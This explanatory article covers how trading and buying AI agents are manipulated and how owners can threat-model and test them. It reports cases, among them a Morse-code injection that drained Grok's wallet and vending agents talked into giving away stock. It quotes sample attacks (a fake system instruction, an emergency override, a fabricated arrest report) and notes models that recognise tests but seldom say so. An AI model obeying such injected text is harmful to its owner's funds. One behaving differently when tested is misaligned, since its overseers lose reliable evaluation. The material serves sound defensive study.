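# How AI Agents That Trade and Buy Can Be Manipulated by Other Agents, and How to Make Them Resist

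## Agents that spend money on what they read

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that reads information and acts on it without a person approving each step. Some agents now handle money. Trading agents decide whether to buy, sell or hold financial assets such as shares or cryptocurrencies, and buying agents choose and pay for products, services or software tools on a user's behalf. Both rely on news, social media posts, product descriptions, ratings and prices that other people supply. Language models have made most of this material easy to produce in bulk, and other agents can write and post it without human help. Someone can therefore influence how an agent spends money by changing what it reads, without tampering with its software.

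False news moved markets long before language models began trading. On 23 April 2013, a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been explosions in the White House and the president was injured. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the resulting fall in the S&P 500 share index at an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The hackers needed a news agency's account to do this, but an agent that reads X, Reddit and investor forums takes in text from anyone who can post there.

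### One trading decision

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, wrote a small trading agent to attack and published its prompt, so readers can follow every step of a decision. The agent is 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. They argue that a retail trader would realistically run something similar, because the profit from a piece of news fades within seconds or minutes, too quickly for a slow model, and because someone checking many stocks a day wants each check to cost almost nothing. Customers of the brokers described below can connect far stronger models, so the argument fits home-made agents better than agents connected to those brokers.

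On each trading day the program gathers, for one stock, the latest prices and trading volume along with standard indicators, among them moving averages of the price over 20 and 50 days. It adds the agent's current holding, its cash and a block of free text containing news and social media posts. All of this goes into a single prompt. The prompt casts the model as a trend-following trader that leans towards buying when the price stands above both averages, leans towards selling when it stands below both, and holds one position at a time. The model returns a short structured record: an action, a number of shares, a price at which to take profits, a price at which to cut losses, and a sentence or two of reasoning. In symbols, the agent is a function

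$$\pi(m, x) = (\alpha, q, tp, sl)$$

where $m$ stands for the market data, $x$ for the text, $\alpha$ for the action (buy, sell or hold), $q$ for the quantity, and $tp$ and $sl$ for the two exit prices.

Suppose a share trades at $210 against averages of $204 and $198. If there is no major news, the agent buys. Then a post is added to $x$ reporting that police arrested the chief executive overnight. Nothing in $m$ has changed and the trend is still upward, but the agent may well hold or sell, because the prompt includes news as a basis for trading. The prompt contains no instruction to check who wrote an item or whether a second outlet carries it.

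### One purchase

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In one example, a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches and receives a list of restaurants with descriptions the restaurants supplied. It messages some of them to ask about the menu and the seating. A restaurant's agent answers, then sends an order proposal listing dishes and prices. The shopping agent accepts the proposal and completes the purchase by sending a payment that names it.

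Bansal and colleagues score the result by what the customer gains:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

$P$ is the price paid, $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is the value of a fully met request, set at twice the average price of the dishes wanted. If flautas average $11, $V$ is $22. A customer who pays $11 at a restaurant with the seating and music she asked for comes out $11 ahead. If the restaurant has no music, $F$ is 0 and she loses $11. Her agent learns about the music from the restaurant's description or the restaurant's agent, and the restaurant has an interest in making the sale.

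Real shopping agents have mostly had to use websites designed for people. OpenAI's Operator, which Bansal and colleagues mention, browses shops as a human customer would, reading product pages, star ratings and search results. For payment, Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a protocol under which an agent pays with a cryptographically signed "mandate". The signature can show that the customer authorised the payment, but not that the goods match their description.

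### Who lets agents trade and buy

Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its systems to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). A customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools. The agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. The service began with shares and now also covers options and crypto, according to the comparison site Finder. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were calling Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood reported these figures when it announced a second version, built into its own app. Users of that version choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Many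 of these agents will therefore run on the same few models.

The in-app agents ask for approval before each trade by default, but the customer can switch that off. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an outside agent can also trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. Several of the sample requests on the same support page send the agent to material that strangers can write. One has it weigh "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" for a stock. Another has it search news and industry reports for "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". For $8 a month, the in-app agents will be able to use an add-on that tracks stories emerging from social media chatter about thousands of US stocks. The customer carries the risk, since under the terms in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the company neither supervises nor audits outside agents.

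Interactive Brokers moved more slowly. When it connected its accounts to Claude on 1 June, clients still had to approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 21 October it introduced Autonomous Trading, which drops that requirement for clients who qualify (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets out fairly strict conditions. The client must first have approved by hand at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The agent trades in a separate partition that the client funds with cash. It may not borrow to trade, sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) or trade penny stocks (very low-priced shares, mostly of small companies). Cutting off the agent's access does not automatically cancel pending orders.

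Other firms fall between these two. Charles Schwab outlined a limited pilot in October in which traders connect one AI model that cannot move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*. Coinbase has let assistants trade and pay from customers' accounts since June, within limits the user sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major assistants. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports both, along with a warning from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, that trading agents can act beyond their authority.

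Robinhood launched a virtual credit card for agents on the same day as its trading service. The customer sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each payment. In one of the company's examples, a pet owner asks for a durable dog toy with a five-star rating for no more than $30. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that the industry had not yet persuaded enough merchants to accept payments from agents or settled who is responsible for fraudulent ones.

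### When influence is manipulation

The risk warnings from Robinhood and Interactive Brokers focus on agents that make errors. A manipulated agent may make no errors, in the sense that it does what its owner asked based on the information it has, but someone else has arranged that information to influence it.

Influence on an agent is manipulation when it is intentional, works by misleading the agent or exploiting a known bias, and benefits the influencer while harming the agent or its owner.

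An honest advertisement does not meet the second condition for manipulation. A shop that truthfully advertises running shoes at $80, in stock in size 9, intends to influence buyers and hopes to profit, but a buying agent that reads the advertisement learns something true from a seller whose interest is plain. The same advertisement could be manipulative if the shop used it to exploit a weakness in the agent. Bansal and colleagues found that shopping agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive. A shop that knew this and rushed out offers so that agents would take its worse shoes before a rival could answer would be exploiting a known bias at the customer's expense.

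A sincere forecast that turns out wrong is harder to classify. Suppose an analyst predicts that a chipmaker's profits will double, believes it, and publishes the forecast. Profits fall, and every agent that bought on the forecast loses money. The analyst wanted readers to believe the forecast, and that belief was false. But the first condition requires the analyst to intend the means as well as the end, and this analyst never meant to mislead anyone. The forecast is therefore not manipulation, even though the agent's owner loses as much as if it were. An agent usually cannot tell a sincere analyst from a dishonest one by reading the text, but giving less weight to claims with weak evidence would help it against both.

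A true claim can also mislead when a hundred paid accounts repeat it. Say a small drug company has won a patent, and a promoter who owns its shares pays the accounts to post the news as if each had found it independently. Every post is accurate, but together they exaggerate how many people thought the patent worth mentioning. An agent that treats agreement as evidence may then buy the promoter's shares at a price it would otherwise have refused. The campaign meets all three conditions, though it would have been advertising if the accounts had disclosed the payment.

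That campaign is coordinated hype, the planned promotion of an asset or product by several accounts posing as independent. Hype is often the middle stage of a pump-and-dump, in which someone buys an asset, promotes it to raise its price, and then sells to those who believed the promotion. If a promoter buys at $1, talks the price up to $3 and sells, late buyers lose money when the price falls back. The scheme works best on obscure shares that few people trade, because a little extra buying moves their price a lot. Interactive Brokers' ban on penny stocks rules out many of these shares, while Robinhood's sample request for little-known tickers leads towards them.

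Wang and Saxena argue that agents make market manipulation cheaper. A traditional promoter has to spend money to generate trading volume, whereas agents that believe a post supply the volume themselves. To profit, the attacker or a partner still needs capital and a brokerage account.

### Instructions and evidence

Outsiders can manipulate an agent through what it reads in two ways, which call for different defences. Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an outsider's instructions instead of its owner's. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, the description of a restaurant, Poblano Palate, contains a fake marker for the end of the description, followed by a supposed system instruction that customers' agents must always select Poblano Palate first. Information injection is false or slanted content that contains no instruction and works because the agent treats it as evidence.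 In Wang and Saxena's plainest example, a post written like breaking news reports that a company's chief executive "was arrested overnight" in a drug trafficking investigation and that regulators will probably freeze the company's assets.

An agent that obeys only its owner can ignore the restaurant's instruction, because the restaurant has no authority over it. The agent doesn't need to know anything about restaurants to do this, only who gave the instruction. This defense is only as reliable as the model's ability to tell its owner's words from everyone else's, which is not trivial when both arrive in one prompt.

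Obeying its owner doesn't protect an agent from a false report of an arrest. The owner told the agent to trade on news, so selling after it reads the report follows those instructions. To resist, the agent would need to know whether the arrest happened, but a false report can match a true one word for word. In Wang and Saxena's tests of the GPT-4o-mini agent, information injection changed 62% of decisions, while injected instructions changed 14%.

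Some attacks combine instructions with information. Wang and Saxena class one template as information, but it opens with an instruction to consider "the following evidence only". The strongest prompt injection in Bansal and colleagues' set combines a fake emergency override with a false claim of an E. coli outbreak at a competing restaurant. An agent that ignored the override but believed the claim would still avoid the competitor.

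### Five routes to a bad decision

The simplest method is a false claim, such as the invented arrest. The claim doesn't have to look like news. Wang and Saxena also fed their agent made-up technical indicators, laid out like the readings traders use, that pointed to a buying opportunity. The agent could in principle have noticed that these conflicted with the real indicators in the same prompt, whereas it had nothing to check the arrest against.

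Fake consensus is the appearance of agreement among many independent parties, created by one party or a coordinated few. In a very crude example, one of Wang and Saxena's templates cites three supposed sources favourable to the stock (a market commentator, a newsletter and some trader discussions), all in a single message by one author.

Prices can mislead even an agent that ignores text. In spoofing, a trader places orders he plans to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. For example, a large buy order makes a stock seem in demand, though the trader will cancel it before anyone can fill it. The order is real until he cancels it, so an agent that checks the market data will find it there.

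Buying agents face slanted listings and rankings. Bansal and colleagues gave restaurants false Michelin and James Beard honours, and in another version a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers. A seller can also manipulate the order in which results appear, or the ratings that an agent relies on when it is sent to find a five-star dog toy.

The last route is direct persuasion, in which another agent talks to the target. The other agent may be a seller's agent in a negotiation or a stranger's agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Unlike a fabricated post, it can answer an objection with a different argument.

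## Finding out who can reach the agent

Before testing an agent, its owner should list every channel it reads, meaning any source of text or numbers that ends up in the model's prompt. Some are easy to overlook, such as the notes the agent saved for itself. For each channel, the owner needs to know who can write to it, what a false identity costs there, how the writer would profit if the agent believed them, and how much the agent could do before anyone noticed. The owner has to compare the cost with the profit, since few people will spend $5,000 to take $500 from an agent.

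### An agent with $20,000

Imagine an agent that trades small crypto tokens with $20,000 of its owner's money and may also buy data that helps it trade. It reads a news feed, a social network, the price of one token and messages from people who sell data. It wakes every 30 minutes and can spend up to $1,000 each time. Its owner checks on it once a day.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Cost of a false identity | How the writer profits | What the agent can do before its owner looks |
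|---|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | Publishers on the feed, anyone who hijacks one of their accounts, and anyone who pays for a press release if the feed carries those | High for a hijacked account, low for a press release from an invented company | Buys the token, plants good news, sells | Put all $20,000 into the token |
| Social network | Anyone with an account | Almost nothing per account | The same, with many accounts posing as independent | The same, and repost the claim to other agents |
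| Token price | Anyone who trades the token | None, but the writer must risk capital | Buys first and sells to the agent at a higher price | Keep buying as its own purchases push the price up |
| Sellers' messages | Any seller the marketplace admits | The price of a seller account | Keeps the payment | Pay for worthless data, then trade on it |

How much the agent can do unnoticed depends on how often it wakes. Many agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on people's own machines and wakes at set intervals to read and act. Zenity, a security firm, puts the default interval for reading Moltbook at 30 minutes, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) puts it at four hours or more. If the imagined agent woke every 30 minutes, it could spend everything within ten hours. If it woke every four hours, or six times a day, it could spend at most $6,000 before its owner looked.

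The price row needs some arithmetic. Small tokens often trade against a pool, a program that holds both dollars and tokens and sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

$$D \times T = k$$

Suppose the pool holds $100,000 and a million tokens, so a token costs 10 cents. An attacker spends $10,000 and receives 90,909 tokens, which raises the price by 21%. The agent mistakes the rise for demand and spends its $20,000. The attacker then sells his tokens for $13,740, a profit of $3,740. The agent's tokens would now sell for $16,260, so it has lost the same $3,740. (This ignores fees and other traders, some of whom would sell into the rise.) If ten such agents had bought, the attacker's profit would have been about $58,000, more than fifteen times as much, because each purchase raises the value of the tokens he already holds. An owner should ask how many other agents read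 the same channel and would react the same way. Rival traders have also used staged prices to trap simpler trading bots.

The same person can write to several of these channels. An attacker who pushes up a token's price can also post that a large investor is buying it, so the agent sees a rumour and a price rise that seem to confirm each other. The list should mark channels that one party could cheaply control together, because agreement between them is weak evidence. It also needs updating when the agent buys something. For example, a data subscription gives its seller a new channel into every later decision.

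### Checking the list for gaps

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts attacks into six classes by the part of the agent they target. The taxonomy doesn't cover what an attack costs or earns, so it can't replace the list above, but it is good for finding channels that an owner has left out.

Content injection traps exploit the difference between a web page as a person sees it and the code an agent reads. A seller can hide instructions in invisible text or in a code comment. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages, in which instructions hidden this way altered 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. A site can also detect agents and serve them a different page. An owner who later opens the same link will find nothing wrong, so he should have the agent save the text it received as well as the link.

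Semantic manipulation traps are the class closest to information injection. An attacker might, for example, call a product "the industry-standard solution". Franklin and colleagues describe, as another example, an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries within the same budget after reading distressing stories unrelated to food. A channel can therefore affect a purchase even if the agent never consults it about the purchase, which is a reason to list everything the agent reads.

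Cognitive state traps corrupt what the agent remembers or looks up. If the imagined agent saves a false claim about a token on Monday, it may find the claim in its notes on Friday with no sign of who made it. In tests by Chen and colleagues in 2024, poisoned memories or reference documents produced the attacker's result more than 80% of the time. The agents' ordinary behaviour mostly stayed the same, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

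Behavioural control traps are commands to take a specific action, such as sending out private data or making a payment. Together with the hidden instructions described above, they cover most prompt injection. Getting an agent to start on such a command is much easier than getting it to finish. On the WASP benchmark, simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal far less often.

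Systemic traps work on many agents at once. A false headline could make many trading agents sell together, or one party could run many identities to create a fake consensus (a Sybil attack). Human-in-the-loop traps target the person who approves the agent's actions, perhaps by sending so many requests that he stops reading them. Franklin and colleagues treat both classes as more theoretical than the others. An owner who relies on approving each trade should still put himself on the list, because an agent that has been deceived still writes the summary he reads before approving.

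### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired it in March. Moltbook is the best public record so far of what people try when they know their readers are agents, some with wallets.

Creating a false identity on Moltbook took little effort. On 31 January the cloud security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit registrations, so a short program could have created millions more. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as one with a simple web request. Until the early hours of 1 February, outsiders could also rewrite any existing post, so an attacker could have put words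 under the name of an agent with a good reputation without having to build that reputation.

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made the first count of attacks in *Risk Assessment Report* (2026). They analysed 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found 506 (2.6%) with embedded instructions to other agents and 3,830 (19.3%) about cryptocurrency. Their table of risks lists all 3,830 under crypto and financial scams, but only 198 posts (1%) matched several signs of a pump-and-dump. The injections were also less alarming than their number suggests. The most active account's 60 posts, nearly all duplicates, asked agents to upvote a post and follow an account. An agent that complied would lose no money, although a promoter could use the votes to make a token look popular. Riegler and Gautam collected the data before Wiz's fix, when outsiders could still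 have altered posts and votes.

A longer record gives a much higher figure for crypto. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 2.19 million posts over 61 days and classes 62.8% of them as token transactions. Most of these were single lines of code that an agent posted to claim a batch of new tokens, which a program outside Moltbook read before crediting the account. Very few were attempts to persuade anyone, and only 8% received a comment. About 11% of the 815,779 posts in ordinary language were about cryptocurrency and finance. That share is a better guide to how much discussion of tokens an agent would encounter in conversation on Moltbook, though it includes honest discussion as well as promotion.

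Some attackers targeted agents' crypto wallets. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that claimed its owner had abused it and promised to share the key to his cryptocurrency in revenge. The story drew agents to the account's other threads, where posts marked as critical told them to build a tool for transferring crypto, with confirmation requests turned off. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. The security firm Permiso found agents running crypto pump schemes, claiming false authority and telling other agents to delete their accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers nine days of Moltbook, classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection, so a filter that looks only for embedded commands would miss many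 of them.

Attackers could also get in through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that OpenClaw users download from a marketplace called ClawHub. Fortune reported that one malicious skill reached the marketplace's front page and tricked users into running a command that fetched scripts for stealing data or crypto wallets. The attacker deceived the users directly and didn't have to convince their agents. On the list, a skill counts as a channel that its publisher can write to.

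It remains unclear how many Moltbook posts agents wrote on their own. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Li tried to estimate the share from the timing of posts. An agent left alone posts when its software triggers it, at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.1, and one with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 12 hours scores above 1. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, which suggests the agent acted on its own, and 36.8% scored above 1, which suggests a person was involved.

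The shutdown after the security breach let Li check the method. The site was down for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running those accounts. But the method would still misclassify a person using a timed script as autonomous, and an agent that responds to events as human-run. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with gaps of about 12 seconds between them. He attributes this to bot farming, though agents can coordinate posts without a person directing them.

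In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that people had instructed the most active manipulators on Moltbook to behave as they did. That matters little to an agent reading the posts, but it makes Moltbook poor evidence that agents decide on their own to deceive each other.

All of these figures count attempts. Zenity Labs did not confirm that any transfer went through, and nobody has published a count of agents that lost money because of something they read on Moltbook. Such a count would be hard to make because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, some injections sit in an agent's stored data and take effect later. By then, the owner may be unable to connect the loss with the post.

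### Agents that lost money

Individual losses are better documented. Some were accidents or ordinary break-ins, although reports tend to describe them all as agents being tricked. Making an agent more sceptical would not have prevented those accidents or break-ins.

The largest loss at listed prices was an accident. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an agent on X with a wallet of $50,000, gave a stranger tokens listed at about $450,000. He had asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's owner, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash. The agent had to start a new session without the information that it already held 5% of a coin strangers had created in its name. It bought about $300 of the coin for the man, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens there for the purchase, and sent them. Pash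 thinks the story about the uncle was made up, so the man may have deceived the agent out of $300, but the rest was a mistake. The tokens were worth less than their listed price. The man sold part of them for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000. Its maintainer said that someone had broken into its control dashboard and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes him but also suggests that the attacker used social media posts to manipulate the bot. There was no technical account of the attack at the time. If the maintainer is right, the attacker used stolen access, and the remedy is to protect the dashboard better.

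The clearest prompt injection happened in May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Bankr, a crypto service that takes orders from posts on X, creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions, then sent Grok a message that got it to post a transfer order. The message was in Morse code, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr carried out the order because it came from the account that controlled the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the three billion tokens he took at $150,000 to $174,000. Bankr's founder said that an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but that the safeguard was lost in a rewrite. Bankr has since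 restored it in a stricter form and says 80% of the money came back. A group representing holders of the stolen token says the attacker offered to return it only after they had obtained his personal details.

It isn't obvious who should have prevented this. xAI had no administrator for the wallet, and Bankr says it held no keys. Franklin and colleagues regard it as an open legal question how to divide liability among an agent's operator, the model's provider and the owner of a website when a compromised agent commits a financial crime.

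The theft shows that the wallet itself is also a channel, though few owners would think to list it. Anyone can send tokens to a public crypto address. In Grok's case a gift changed what the agent could do, and in Lobstar Wilde's case a gift left the agent with a balance it misread. The table for the imagined agent with $20,000 should have a fifth row for its wallet, where a false identity costs nothing and the writer pays only for the gift.

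The best-documented losses from deception by content come from trials that Anthropic set up with 2025 models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude, which employees goaded into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In a later trial, a similar agent ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks, starting with $1,000. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. They also staged a boardroom coup against a second agent that supervised the first as chief executive, according to the Journal's article in the AI Incident Database. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at more than $1,000. The newsroom agent needed approval to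 spend more than $80 on a purchase, but that limit didn't stop it from setting its prices to zero. A list of what an agent can do before anyone notices should therefore include what it can give away.

The people who fooled these agents were testing them, with Anthropic's consent. A criminal who did the same to a trading agent would be harder to catch. The theft from Grok's wallet appeared on a public ledger as a transfer to a stranger, but when false posts lead an agent to buy a token, the record shows only an ordinary trade that lost money.

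## Choosing what to measure

To measure how a false post affects an agent's decision, a tester has to run the agent twice on the same day's data, once with the post and once without, and compare the decisions. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the manipulation changes the decision. Researchers calculate this rate in two ways, which can give quite different figures for the same runs.

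### Two formulas

Wang and Saxena count any change. They record what their agent decides from the ordinary news, then add a fake item and run the agent again, ten times in their main test:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{\text{attacked runs whose decision differs from the undisturbed one}}{\text{all attacked runs}}$$

A decision here means the action and the number of shares. It doesn't include the exit prices, because they vary slightly from run to run anyway. Wang and Saxena chose this measure because any change in a decision can make somebody money. For instance, a trader who has sold a stock short gains if fake bad news makes agents sell it.

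Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested teams of trading agents on Bitcoin and four large US stocks. They count only changes to the action the attacker wanted, and they leave out days on which the agents had already chosen it:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{target}} = \frac{\text{days switched to the target}}{\text{days on which the undisturbed decision was not the target}}$$

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to buy, and a tester runs the agent over 100 days. Without fake news, the agent buys on 40 of those days. When the tester adds fake items to its news, 30 decisions change, 24 of them to BUY. The first formula counts every changed decision and gives 30 out of 100, or 30%. The second leaves out the 40 days on which the agent would have bought anyway and gives 24 out of 60, or 40%. An owner who wants to know how often text from strangers changes the agent's decisions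 needs the first figure. The second is closer to what an attacker with tokens to sell would want to know. It also suits buying agents, because a seller usually promotes one particular product.

The second formula's weakness is that its denominator, the number of days on which the agent had not already decided to buy, varies between agents. In one of Na and colleagues' designs, a team running on GPT-4.1 had 250 such days. The same design running on Qwen3 had only 45, because it chose to buy nearly every day, so the two success rates describe different sets of days. In another test, a 100% success rate on Microsoft shares was based on three days. Testers should report the denominator. They can also report the change in the share of all days that end in BUY, as Na and colleagues do. In the example, if the six other changes were all lost purchases, the agent would buy on 58 days instead of 40,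 a rise of 18 percentage points.

Counting any change can also miss an agent's vulnerability. False bad news can't cause a sale that the agent was going to make anyway, so a rate of 0% may mean only that the agent was already planning to sell.

Comparisons between studies are harder still. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to make chatbots break their rules, traces misleading comparisons partly to how researchers combine attempts and partly to test prompts that don't represent the harm being studied. Both problems arise with trading agents. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, each of the 22 faked events succeeded every time on at least one stock, but the weakest had an average success rate of 22% across all 15 stocks. For the same agent and the same faked events, a paper that reported the highest success rate would look far more alarming than one that reported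 the average.

### Controls

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some decisions may change without an attack. The tester should therefore also run the case without an attack repeatedly. Wang and Saxena ran it ten times for each of 15 stocks and saw no change in 150 runs. But their agent makes a single call to a single model, and larger systems are noisier. Na and colleagues repeated 31 of their experiments three times with identical settings and the models' randomness set to zero. The attack success rate still moved by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions, and by more than 11 points in about one comparison in ten. In such a system, a defence that seemed to cut attack success from 30% to 26% might have had no effect.

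If an agent sometimes changes its decisions when it isn't attacked, the tester can subtract that rate from the rate under attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, did this by running the same documents without the injected instruction. If 30% of decisions change under attack and 8% change without one, the attack accounts for about 22 percentage points.

Another possibility is that any added text would disturb the agent, whatever its content. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their repeated runs don't rule this out. Removing the named source or the urgency from one fake cut its success from 100% to 0%, which is partial evidence against this explanation, but that test used only one stock. Adding a neutral text would test this more directly. The text should match the fake in length, format and position and concern the same company, but contain nothing a trader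 would act on. A notice that the annual meeting will take place in the usual hall would be suitable.

The tester then has two results for every day, one with the fake and one with the neutral text, and should compare them day by day. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, uses the exact McNemar test for paired results like these. The test ignores days on which both texts had the same effect and compares the counts for the rest. Suppose the fake alone changed the decision on eight days and the neutral text alone changed it on two. If the texts were equally disruptive, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. For a split of nine to one, the figure is about 2%, which is better evidence that the fake did something the neutral text didn't.

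Small samples leave a lot of room even when the result is unanimous. Two of Wang and Saxena's fakes changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. The lowest true rate compatible with $N$ successes out of $N$, by the usual 95% standard, is

$$L = 0.025^{1/N}$$

a case of the Clopper–Pearson interval that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also uses. For 15 stocks $L$ is 78%. In other words, if the fake really worked on 78% of stocks, a tester who tried 15 would still see a clean sweep one time in 40. Wang and Saxena put 15 in the formula, though they had 150 runs, because ten runs on the same stock are not ten independent facts. Using 150 would have given a lower limit of 98%, which is much too confident. With five successes out of five, the true rate could be below half.

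The same arithmetic applies to defences. A filter that stops all 15 attacks in a test may still let through up to 22% of attacks once deployed. It would have to stop 72 in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%.

The test period also matters. Na and colleagues used only market data from after their models' training had ended, so that the models could not trade on prices in their training data. Tests with fake news should use later data for another reason as well. A model trained on last year's news may reject a fake story about a chief executive's arrest in March because its training data contains no such arrest, but this won't help it reject fake stories about events after its training.

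### Decisions and money

An attacker who controls whether an agent buys doesn't necessarily cause a loss, because the profit also depends on the market. In a rising market, Wang and Saxena's agent ended up richer on average after repeated false good news than it would have been without it. Na and colleagues also found that attack success rates did not track losses. An owner who checked only his balance might conclude that the manipulation had helped him, even though an attacker was choosing his trades.

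Counting only changed decisions is also misleading, because it treats a switch from ten shares to twelve the same as a switch from no shares to the whole account. Similarly, if a false award leads a shopping agent to choose a restaurant that is just as good and no more expensive, the agent has been deceived but the customer has lost nothing. Testers should therefore separately report the attack success rate and the difference in final value between the attacked and undisturbed accounts at the same prices. The largest position the attack produced is also worth reporting, because it indicates how much the owner could have lost in a worse market.

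### Labelled and unlabelled fakes

How a tester presents a fake news item can matter more than the choice of model. In most of their experiments, including the one behind the 62% figure, Wang and Saxena added the fake at the end of the news under a marker identifying it as adversarial, which no attacker would do. In October 2026 they reported comparing this with placing the same fakes at the top of the news as ordinary headlines, with no marker.

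The experiment tested the 12 faked events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini on three stocks (Apple, Tesla and Nvidia), with three repeats, for 108 trials per model in each condition. A faked event counted as successful if it changed the model's action in any way.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
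| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

An owner who saw only the labelled test would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and thought it immune. Without the label, it was still the hardest of the four models to fool, but its lead over GPT-4o-mini shrank from 34 points to 14. GPT-4.1-mini did no better with the label than without it. The labelled test therefore partly measured whether a model heeds a warning, which helps only when someone supplies one.

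Wang and Saxena point out that they changed the marker and the position at the same time. A model might give more weight to the first headline it reads, which could account for some of the 46 points. To separate the two effects, they would also need to test a labelled item at the top and an unlabelled one at the end. The trials covered only three stocks, and the fakes were chosen for their effect on GPT-4o-mini, so different fakes might work better on the other models. These limitations don't make the 0% result valid. Anyone testing an agent should put the fake where an attacker could put it, in the format the feed normally uses.

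### When the model suspects a test

Models can pick up hints of a test that are subtler than a label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined. It scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models seldom mention that they suspect a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching an agent's stated reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss most cases.

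It is less clear whether suspicion changes what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

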